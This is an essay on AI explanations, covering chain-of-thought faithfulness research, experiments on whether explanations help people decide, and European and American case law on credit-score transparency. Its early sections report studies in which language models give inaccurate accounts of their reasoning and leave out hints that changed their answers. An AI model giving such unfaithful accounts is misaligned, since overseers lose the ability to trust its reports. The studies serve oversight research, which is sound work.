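A language model can describe its own reasoning in fluent prose, which makes it more important to check whether the description matches what the model did. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum, while another determined the last digit from combinations the model had learned. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one, and then adding the tens.

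The description doesn't match the graph, but someone checking it for mistakes would find none, because the method it describes is correct and gives the correct answer. The model probably learned to explain addition from text written by people, but learned to do addition separately during training. Its account resembles those of the shoppers who gave sensible reasons for choosing between identical stockings.

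Reasoning text that a model writes before it answers has a better chance of being faithful than an account it gives afterward, because the model can use what it has written. To test whether the reasoning text is faithful, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning text mentions the hint.

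The best-known results come from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which Young (2026) describes in *Lie to Me*. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The texts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. More encouragingly, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason before answering mentioned such cues significantly more often than ordinary models did.

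Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions and six types of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often, in 39.7% of its cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often, in 89.9%. Training method predicted this rate better than model size did.

The acknowledgement rate also varied widely with the type of hint. Across the 12 models, it was 53.9% for hints that appealed to someone's opinion and 35.5% for hints that relied on consistency. Young also cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single rate for a model is therefore weak evidence of whether it will acknowledge a different kind of influence, such as a remark about an applicant's neighbourhood.

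The rates also depend on how cases are classified. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. One difficulty is deciding whether a statement like "The note suggests C, but I will check" counts as an acknowledgement, since it mentions the hint without indicating that the hint determined the answer.

Young's keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which also covers 12 open models, reports that in 55.4% of the cases where a hint had an effect, only the reasoning text acknowledged it. In 11.8%, neither the reasoning nor the answer did. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it in their answers. A keyword search cannot establish that, but it does show that people who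 see only the answer will usually find no acknowledgement of the hint. Many customers of commercial models see only the answer, because the companies withhold the full reasoning.

All 12 models are older than the strongest ones in use at the end of 2026. The rates vary too much between models to assume, without testing, that the newer ones do better or worse.

Planted hints can show that a model left something out of its explanation, but not whether it used the reasons it gave. Researchers can test this by altering the reasoning text. Young describes earlier work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut the text short or inserted mistakes and then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer despite a mistake inserted in one step, it probably did not depend on that step. The answers depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others.

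Researchers can also ignore the model's account and test the prompt instead. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) replace parts of a prompt with blanks and see whether a chosen feature of the output, such as toxic language, becomes less common. They run each version repeatedly because a language model can give different outputs to the same prompt. A lender could run the application 100 times with the late payment and 100 times with it blanked out. If refusals fell from 90 to 30, the late payment clearly mattered. Because the model may count missing information against the applicant, the lender should also try replacing the late payment with an on-time one.

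### Testing an explanation for a particular use

Nobody can show that LIME, SHAP or a model's reasoning text is faithful in general, because people use each of them to support different claims. A useful test involves predicting from the claim what the model will do, then running the model to check.

It is easy to check whether a counterfactual letter matches what the model did. An outsider picks 300 of the lender's letters at random, makes the change named in each, and reruns the model. If the model approves all 300 applicants, the outsider can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the lender's letters are false. The lender should not pick the letters, and the outsider has to repeat the test when the model changes.

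Checking a claim that something had no influence requires a wider search. To test "your postcode played no part", the tester has to change the postcode for many applicants and also vary their other details, because a postcode might matter only for people with a short credit history. Even then, the test can only put an upper limit on how often the postcode matters and can't prove that it never does.

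A developer might use SHAP to decide which inputs to remove from a model, expecting that removing those with the smallest SHAP values will hardly affect the outputs. To test this, the developer should compare the effect of removing those inputs with the effect of removing the same number at random. If random removal works equally well, the SHAP values did not help the developer choose.

To test a language model that assesses loan applications, the tester can add a remark about the applicant's neighbourhood to 1,000 applications and compare the decisions with and without it, repeating the runs to rule out chance. If the remark changes 40 decisions and the reasoning text cites it as a factor in 30, the text has omitted an influence on the other 10. The tester should also count how often the text cites the remark when it made no difference, and have people check how a sample of the texts were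 classified.

Whether 30 out of 40 is good enough depends on what the text is used for. An investigator looking for signs of discrimination could use it, because whenever the text cites the neighbourhood as a factor, the investigator can check by rerunning the application. But the lender could not tell a refused applicant that the neighbourhood played no part just because the text didn't mention it, since in this test the text left out the remark in a quarter of the cases where the remark had changed the decision.

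## Whether people can use the explanations they are given

Suppose a lender writes to tell an applicant that a late payment led to the refusal of their loan. The explanation is accurate, and rerunning the model without that payment produces an approval. The applicant knows the payment belongs to someone else and phones the lender, but the call centre staff cannot change a score and don't know who can, so the accurate explanation doesn't help the applicant get the loan.

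### Information without power

In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford question the common assumption that people who can see a system can also know how it works and govern it. They describe ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. *Transparent to whom* adds that algorithmic accountability requires a critical audience. For a lender, that audience would be people who understand its disclosures well enough to object and who can make it answer them.

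Laws required companies to inform their customers long before anyone worried about AI. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the legal scholars Schneider and Ben-Shahar (2010) blame the failure of these laws partly on politics and the incentives of the companies that have to comply, but most of all on people's limited ability to use the information. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) gives the example of the long terms that people click through, and concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

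That conclusion is too sweeping. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that the two scholars ignore many situations in which mandatory disclosure seems to work. The washing instructions on a shirt are short and available when somebody needs them. A lender's refusal letter can also be short, and it reaches people when they want to know why they were refused. A 40-page description of the lender's model has neither advantage. The criticism of mandatory disclosure is therefore stronger against publishing documents for everyone than against giving one person a reason.

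Even with a short reason, the applicant needs time to get their credit file, find the mistake and write to the lender. They may also need expertise. Huang and Grote cite a 2025 argument by Grote and Paulo that people need both statistical literacy and knowledge of the subject to interpret algorithmic explanations correctly, and that one can't assume laypeople have them. An applicant who reads "late payment: −25" has to know what the lender compared them with. A lawyer or statistician could help, but might cost more than the loan is worth to the applicant.

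To use an explanation, an applicant also needs someone who has to respond to her challenge. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) imagines a woman whose lender cites her short credit history and high debts as the reasons for its decision. The lender has met its duty to explain, but she has no way to challenge whether the decision was correct. The paper also discusses six cases involving online platforms that failed on points of legal doctrine despite full scrutiny of the algorithm, so more information about the algorithm would not have changed the results.

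Explanations often tell people how to change their situation, for example by paying off a loan, so that the model will give a different answer next time. Freiesleben and colleagues contrast this with contesting a decision, which means arguing that the model is wrong about the person as they are now. People can follow the first kind of advice alone, but contesting a decision also involves the decision-maker. Someone refused a loan because many people in their neighbourhood default could object, but the outcome would depend on negotiation with the lender.

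### An apartment with three bathrooms

People who use a model in their work have fewer of these problems. A loan officer, for example, is paid to read the explanation and can often act on it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people use it well. Participants saw the model's own formula, so an unfaithful explanation could not have caused any failure.

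In the first experiment, 1,250 people in the United States estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. One group had no model, and the rest had help from a model that predicted prices by adding up weighted facts about each apartment. The model used either two facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the prediction. After ten practice rounds in which they learned the real prices, participants looked at twelve more apartments. For each one, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

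People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions, so in that sense they understood it. But they did not follow its predictions any more closely than people who saw only the outputs of the eight-fact model followed that model's. Following the predictions more closely would have helped, because on ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants.

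The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, it added $1,050,000 for the bathrooms and predicted far too high a price. People who could see the model's weights had the information to notice this, yet they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to those in the rest of the country. For the other odd apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model made better estimates than people who had one.

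The researchers suspected that the weights gave people too much to look at, and two further experiments support this. In one, about 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. Those who then saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than people who saw the weights in the earlier experiments. In the other, some participants saw a note that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

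These results cast doubt on part of Rudin's case for readable models. A judge who had the COMPAS formula could see that it leaves out the current charge, as Rudin argued, but might not notice this among everything else on the page. A sentence such as "This score ignores the current charge" would probably help more. However, the participants were laypeople paid a small flat fee, and a judge who used the same formula for years might learn its weaknesses.

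### Advice with and without reasons

Most experiments on decision quality compare people who receive only an AI system's advice with people who also receive an explanation. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of tasks in which each decision was either right or wrong. In comparisons involving 7,706 participants, adding explanations to the advice improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person with explanations would do better than about 54% of people who had only the advice, compared with 50% if explanations had no benefit.

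Advice and explanations together improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations over no help, so most of the benefit probably came from the advice. The benefit of the explanations may be even smaller than 0.09. It was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the studies that Haag rated as having a low risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with a high risk.

Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. The estimate for counterfactuals was −0.02, but this is weak evidence against them because they are meant mainly for applicants, and these studies measured whether the decision-maker got the decision right.

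Some individual studies report much larger benefits. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI system. Judging by the results, the system was right about 60% of the time.

| What came with the AI's answer | Participants agreed when it was right | Participants corrected it when it was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
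|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw only the AI's answers did worse than the AI alone. Those who also read the language model's explanations did better than the AI alone, but they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

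The task probably helps explain the size of this benefit. An LSAT question contains almost everything needed to answer it, so participants can check each step of an explanation against the text. A loan officer cannot check a repayment prediction this way, because the application does not show whether the applicant will repay.

Explanations can also improve results simply by making people agree with the AI more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment published in November, explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns that these results are not evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. If explanations only make people more likely to agree with the AI, they will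 help when it is usually right and do harm when it is usually wrong.

An explanation is more likely to improve a decision if it contains something the person did not already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot deceptive texts. They were bad at this on their own, and all three kinds of explanation tested reliably helped. In the other, people judged the sentiment of a text. The explanations told them little they could not see for themselves, and their judgments hardly improved. The paper suggests first testing how well people do without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply the information they lack.

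Experts may therefore gain less than beginners. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) includes a study of dermatologists in which AI advice with explanations was no better than advice without them. The dermatologists' accuracy rose by 3 percentage points when they and the AI made independent judgments that were then combined. Across 16 sets of conditions in which a total of 1,423 people received explained advice, combining independent judgments was more accurate than explained advice in 11. It was less accurate in a study of fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51.1% of the time and so had little to contribute.

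The lender could similarly have its loan officers assess each application before they see the score. This would take more time, but the apartment experiments also suggest that people catch more of a model's mistakes when they have formed their own view first.

### Learning when to disagree

In most of these experiments, people never find out whether they were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) argues that this has made explanations look worse than they are. The paper re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier review, which had found that people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. A typical study had a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback.

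Berger and colleagues used the same comparison. When people had explanations but no feedback, the combination of person and AI scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the two. When they had both, it scored 0.30 above, though the range of uncertainty ran from −0.18 to 0.48. (This is a tougher standard than Haag's. Explanations could slightly improve what people do with advice and still leave them worse than the AI alone.)

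It makes sense that people need feedback, because an explanation can teach them when to distrust a model only if they find out when the model was wrong. But the evidence is tentative, because only 10 of the 74 studies included feedback and none assigned it at random. Those 10 may have had better results for other reasons.

Hospitals could provide feedback fairly easily in some cases. A radiologist who reads an explanation might see the biopsy result the following week, but a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid. The lender could still have its officers practice on old loans, although these would include only applicants it had approved.

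### An unfavourable ruling

People affected by a decision may value an explanation even if it does not improve the decision. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments on how fair people thought court proceedings were. Participants rated human judges as fairer than AI ones, but the gap narrowed when the AI's rulings were easier to interpret.

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin found a similar effect on trust. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had used AI to help make a decision against them, according to a press release of 10 November 2026, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation in the case, and a third got no explanation. Brian Barry's staff page, Trinity College Dublin's *Professor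 Brian Barry*, lists his 2025 workshop presentation "Explanation matters", which was probably about this research.

On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Their emotional trust in it rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 if they had read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 if they had read how it reached its recommendation. On average, people with explanations still leaned towards appealing.

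Lower intention to appeal is good news if the ruling was right. The losing side saves money and worry, and the court has more time for other cases. If the ruling was wrong, the explanation has discouraged someone from correcting it. A court cannot tell which has happened by counting appeals, as some invented figures show. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases, and 100 of those rulings are wrong:

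| Explanation | Appeals against the 900 correct rulings | Appeals against the 100 wrong rulings | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| One that only reassures people | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| One that helps people spot mistakes | 240 | 60 | 300 |

Reassuring and informative explanations both cut the number of appeals by a quarter. But the reassuring kind leads 10 people with wrong rulings to give up, while the informative kind leads 20 more people with wrong rulings to appeal.

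The Dublin figures do not separate correct rulings from wrong ones, but they give some reason to suspect that explanations make people less inclined to appeal by reassuring them. A general account of how the AI works contains nothing about how a person's own case was decided, so it gives them little help in finding a mistake there. Yet it lowered the intention to appeal almost as much as the account of the recommendation did. A feeling of respect also accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Courts should treat people with respect whatever effect it has on appeals. But a court or lender that wanted fewer complaints could get them by giving people a polite, general explanation that did nothing to expose its errors.

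The experiment measured what people said they would do in an imagined case. Someone who had really lost their home or benefits might be harder to reassure, and would also have to consider the cost of an appeal.

### A trial with real refusals

There is little evidence on whether explanations help people overturn real decisions. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations of AI in the UK justice system, found no study of what happened to people whose cases went through an AI-assisted process. The evaluations mostly measured efficiency and how well the tools performed their tasks. The Australian welfare program that averaged people's yearly income is more encouraging, because people could correct its demands once campaigners had publicised the method. But the campaigners had done much of the work, and nobody had randomly assigned which people learned the method.

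A lender could run a much better test with 20,000 real refusals. It would send a randomly chosen half of the applicants a bare refusal and the other half a letter with the specific reasons. Within each half, it would randomly give applicants either the usual customer service number or the name of an employee who could reverse the decision and had to reply within two weeks. Where the law already requires reasons, the lender would compare the legal minimum with a fuller letter.

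After the deadline for appeals, independent reviewers would check every file against the original records, and the lender would correct any mistakes that appeals had missed. The main result would be the share of mistaken refusals that applicants had overturned themselves. The reviewers would also report how many correct refusals applicants had challenged, how long the appeals took, and whether applicants with less education or money did worse.

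If 5% of the refusals rested on a mistake in the records, there would be about 1,000 such refusals, or 250 in each of the four groups. Suppose applicants who received a bare letter overturned 25 of their 250, and those who were given reasons overturned 50. A trial of this size would detect a difference that large nearly nine times out of ten.

If Ananny and Crawford's criticism is right, reasons should do little to help applicants who have only the customer service number, and much more to help those who can reach the employee with the power to reverse decisions. If reasons help both groups about equally, then lack of information was the main obstacle. And if the employee reverses as many mistakes for people who got no reasons as for people who did, the lender should fund employees with this power before spending money on better explanations.

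## How law weighs a right to explanation against secrecy

In the European Union (EU), many people refused credit already have the right to reach a person at the lender who can reconsider the decision. They can also ask for the reasons under three overlapping laws. Lenders and credit bureaus often reply that the reasons are a trade secret, and courts have been deciding for more than a decade when that justifies withholding them. Many of the leading cases concern credit scores.

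### Three European rights to reasons

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the oldest of the three laws, has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that an organisation makes solely by automated processing, if they have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. The organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a statute allows it or the person has agreed. Even then, the person can usually give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to these decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences. They have to ask for it, and the organisation normally has a month to answer.

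People can also get a copy of their own data and have errors corrected, whether or not anyone has made an automated decision about them. A loan applicant whose file contains somebody else's late payment can find the entry this way. An explanation would show whether the lender refused the loan because of that entry.

The new Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026. A directive binds governments, so borrowers rely on the national law implementing it. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can ask for an explanation whenever the lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The lender must explain the assessment clearly, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. Górski points out that the threshold for an explanation is much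 lower than under the GDPR, because automated processing only has to be "involved". A lender therefore cannot avoid the duty to explain by having an employee click "refuse" after the software has produced a score.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers a wider range of decisions, including many in hiring, education and welfare. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article can apply even when the deployer's staff make the final decision, so it could help a job applicant whom a manager rejected after reading a software ranking.

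Credit scoring is on the high-risk list too, but Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not provide the same right. Górski concludes that Article 18(8) applies instead for credit scoring. A borrower might still argue that the words "to the extent" mean Article 86 covers whatever Article 18(8) does not, such as an account of how a loan officer used the score. The directive does not cover mortgages, so Article 86 may matter more for them.

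The starting date of Article 86 is not entirely clear. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000 Fine* (2025) gives it as 2 August 2026, the date in the Act as adopted. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027. The European Commission's original proposal for the delay covered the rules that define a high-risk system but did not mention Article 86, which is in a different chapter. Under that wording, the right to explanation began in August 2026, but a deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the definition applies.

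### The score formula in 2014

A woman sued the German credit bureau SCHUFA to learn how it had calculated her scores, after wrong information from the bureau had caused her car loan to fall through. In January 2014 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held under older German law that SCHUFA had to tell her which data about her had gone into the scores, but did not have to reveal the formula. The court treated the weights, the statistical values and the comparison groups into which SCHUFA sorted people as part of the secret formula, so brief general statements about the method were enough.

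The judgment left customers with no one to explain their score. A bank refuses them a loan, or offers a worse one, because of the score but tells them nothing about it, and the bureau does not give them meaningful information about the logic behind it either (Blasek, 2025, lecture slide).

The bureau could also argue in its defence that it only calculated a number and that the bank made any decision. If so, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions did not apply to the bureau.

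### When a score becomes a decision

The EU Court of Justice rejected that defence in December 2023, in the case of a woman whom a lender had turned down after receiving her SCHUFA score. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the law would have a gap, because the duty to explain would fall on the bank, which could not explain the score, instead of on the bureau, which could.

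Bloomberg Law's *EU Court Delivers Blow to Consumer Credit Rating Firm Schufa* (2023) reported the ruling as a ban on giving the scores "a determining role" in credit decisions, though the exceptions in Article 22 still apply. As PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* explains, the court left national courts to decide case by case whether banks give the scores such a role, and German courts then disagreed.

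Much of the disagreement was over proof. In June 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Nuremberg put the whole burden of proof on the customer (OLG Nürnberg, 2025). It did not require the bureau to show how its clients used the scores, because the bureau knew no more than the customer about how those clients made their decisions. The court was right about that, but under its approach a customer could have a right to an explanation and almost never be able to prove it.

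### An account of what was actually done

In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what an explanation has to contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated check by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The bureau then sent her information suggesting that her credit was particularly good. According to the Advocate General's opinion, however, the bureau had profiled her as unable to afford the €10 a month.

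According to the SAFE Finance Blog, an expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the bureau should disclose the data behind each input to the model, the value of every input for this customer, and exactly how the model turned inputs into a score. The expert also wanted a list of other people the bureau had scored under the same rules, which would have let the customer check whether it had treated her like everyone else.

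The EU Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 (C-203/22) that a credit bureau must describe to a customer, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Giving her the algorithm or a description of every step would not meet this standard, because she could not understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

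The EU court also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed material to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, but the EU court ruled that national law may not decide in advance which side's interests prevail.

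The word "actually" matters most in this case. A letter about typical factors would not have explained the contradiction between the customer's good rating and the refusal. The ruling also gives some legal weight to faithfulness, since an account of a procedure the bureau did not use would fail the test, however clear it was.

German authorities and courts soon applied these rules. In 2025 Hamburg's data-protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for automatically rejecting credit card applications from people with good credit and then failing to explain the rejections properly. In November the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had referred the 2023 case to the EU court, ruled against SCHUFA over a score of 85.96%. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that SCHUFA had not explained which factors produced the score or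 how they were weighted, and that the court required the data-protection authority to enforce the duty to explain.

### The SCHUFA judgments of October 2026

The Federal Court of Justice returned to the question on 21 October 2026, in four cases (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25). SCHUFA won all four appeals, and *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026), written from the court's press release, fairly called the result a win for the data collectors. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) was also fair in later describing the written reasons as a defeat on secrecy.

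In 2023, SCHUFA had sent each claimant a letter listing the scores it had given to businesses over the previous twelve months, with a rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or the length of the person's credit history. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, reports that in the first case, the man's estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% across enquiries from the same bank. The letter did not explain why the estimates varied.

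The man sued, and a regional court in Chemnitz rejected his request for an account of how his score was calculated. In October 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Dresden granted part of the request. It ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the criteria that influenced his score "most strongly" and to explain its *Aussagekraft*, roughly how informative the score is, but did not order SCHUFA to disclose the algorithm.

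The Federal Court of Justice set aside the parts of the Dresden judgments that went against SCHUFA and sent all four cases back for a new hearing. The Dresden court had thought it irrelevant whether a score had harmed the person. The Federal Court of Justice held that a person has a right to an explanation of the calculation only if a company relied decisively on the score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The right does not depend on whether the automated decision was lawful.

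The court also found the terms "most strongly" and *Aussagekraft* ("informative value") too vague for an order, because it would be unclear exactly what SCHUFA had to do to comply. The claimants may rewrite these requests.

Oddly, SCHUFA may not have to explain the "base score", a general figure that it gives people to inform them about themselves. The man's was 20.22% out of a theoretical 100%. SCHUFA says that it never sends this score to businesses. If the Dresden court accepts this, nobody can have refused him because of the score, and he has no right under this rule to learn how SCHUFA calculated it.

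### Proving that the score mattered

The court required harm but made it much easier to prove. Pfitzer explains that the court relied on the principle of effectiveness, under which national procedure must not make EU rights useless in practice. A customer, a bureau and a bank are involved, and none of them has all the information.

A claimant now has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable decision about a contract, by that company or an affiliate, followed at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. The judges expressly departed from stricter rulings by six higher regional courts, including Nuremberg's. They also rejected the argument based on banks' legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, because that duty does not show how much weight a bank gives the score in practice.

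Suppose a bureau sends an applicant's score to a lender on Monday and the lender's refusal arrives on Wednesday. The applicant needs to show no more than this. The bureau could respond with evidence that the lender refused because a payslip was missing, but it would have to get that evidence from the lender. It seems fair to place this difficulty on the bureau because, unlike the applicant, it can require lenders by contract to keep such records.

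### What SCHUFA would have to explain

If Dresden finds that a score was decisive, the 2023 letter was not enough. The letter rated each type of data only with a mark between "++" and "–". According to Pfitzer, SCHUFA must then explain the criteria behind those ratings, explain how it weighs the types of data against one another, and address obvious puzzles such as widely different scores for the same bank. It does not have to supply a complex formula or describe each step.

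SCHUFA had objected that such explanations would reveal a trade secret. The court rejected this as a general objection. Even a real trade secret has no absolute protection, and an authority or court must weigh it against the claimant's interest. This is a clear change from 2014, when the weights were protected as part of the formula. SCHUFA can still argue that a particular detail is secret and explain what harm its release would do, so some weights may stay secret.

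The GDPR also does not entitle anyone to an account of a score's *Aussagekraft*, if that term means the score's scientific soundness. A claimant may learn that a short credit history counted heavily against them, but not how well credit history predicts default. This limit excludes much of the justification Górski wants lenders to give.

Section 37a of Germany's data protection act, a new provision on scoring, came into force on 20 November 2026. A government draft from 2024 would have given people the weights of the most influential criteria and the *Aussagekraft* (informative value) of their score, in almost the same words Dresden later used. In February, the industry association Bitkom (2026) welcomed a later draft's aim of legal certainty but thought the draft failed to achieve it, and objected to an absolute ban on using address data.

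The October judgments concern old letters, and SCHUFA has since published the points behind its new score. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) argues that the judgments still matter because they govern automated scoring under the GDPR in general. Hubrig praises the presumption but objects that people get an explanation only after they have lost a loan or a flat. In Hubrig's view, this turns a right of self-determination into a tool for limiting damage.

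The criticism is strongest if explanations are for planning, as Vredenburgh thinks they partly are. Someone who wants to prepare for a mortgage application next year needs to know the rule before anyone refuses them. The harm requirement matters less if explanations are for contesting decisions, because before the harm there is no decision to contest. The court had some basis for its reading, because Article 15(1)(h) refers to the decisions in Article 22, which must significantly affect the person. But Article 15(1)(h) requires information "at least in those cases", so it does not stop a company from giving it in other cases.

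Courts elsewhere have considered when the duty to explain applies and what an explanation must contain. In June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court annulled a lower ruling in a dispute about whether the duty requires a concrete automated decision (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). In that case, a mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019 to decide whether to let him pay by invoice or in instalments. Górski cites a 2023 ruling in which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal required disclosure of only the general weights that a system applies to everyone. In the first SCHUFA case, the EU court's Advocate General thought people should learn both the general weights and the reasons for their own result.

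### Source code in Spain

Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, took a different legal route and won the right to see a program's source code. The Spanish government uses the program, called BOSCO, to decide who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio found that BOSCO was refusing people who were entitled to the discount, and in 2018 it asked for the code under Spain's transparency law. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security. Two courts sided with the government, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered it to give Civio access.

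The Supreme Court treated access to public information as a right of constitutional importance that matters more as officials use software for more decisions. The government owned the program and was not selling it, so its interest in secrecy was weaker than a private firm's. The court accepted that disclosure carries some security risk but noted that outside scrutiny can also help find weaknesses.

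Civio's right came from a law about public records, not from data protection law. It covered the whole program, and Civio did not have to show that BOSCO had refused it a discount. The refused applicant could use such a law only against a public lender.

The remedy also suited BOSCO, because people wrote its rules into the code. For a trained model, campaigners would have to ask for the parameters and test data as well. Whether Spanish courts would order their release is an open question.

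### Liberty and jobs in American courts

The United States has no general right to an explanation. Eric Loomis, the defendant in *State v. Loomis* (2016), pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret.

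The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It said that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the scores, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But the court restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may not rely on a score as the deciding factor, and the report they receive must include warnings about the tool's limitations, including that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors.

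This protects defendants much less than it seems to. Checking the inputs would expose a false conviction on the record but not a factor given the wrong weight, and a judge who reads the warning learns to be careful but not whether the score might be too high or too low. The court's second reason is also hard to test, because nobody can rerun the hearing to check a judge's claim that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

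A federal court in Texas was more demanding a year later, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*. The district rated teachers with a secret statistical program that estimated how much their students had improved, and it could end their contracts over low ratings. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the ratings. The district admitted that it would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's rating, because it would have to rerun the whole analysis, which could change other teachers' results.

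The court refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that this violated due process. It accepted that the software company had a right to its secrets and did not order disclosure. If a public agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the judge wrote, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The parties then settled, and the district agreed not to end teachers' contracts using ratings the teachers could not verify.

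This answers the trade secret argument well because it separates owning a secret from using it against people. The company can keep its program secret, but the district has to find another way to judge teachers. That gives firms that want public customers a reason to disclose more. But due process binds the state and mainly protects things people already have, such as a job under contract, so it places no duty on a private lender that refuses someone a new loan.

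In criminal cases, courts sometimes give defendants access to the secret material itself. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the defence could examine the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA program, but required confidentiality, much as Wexler recommends. A California court had accepted the same program in Billy Ray Johnson's trial without such a review.

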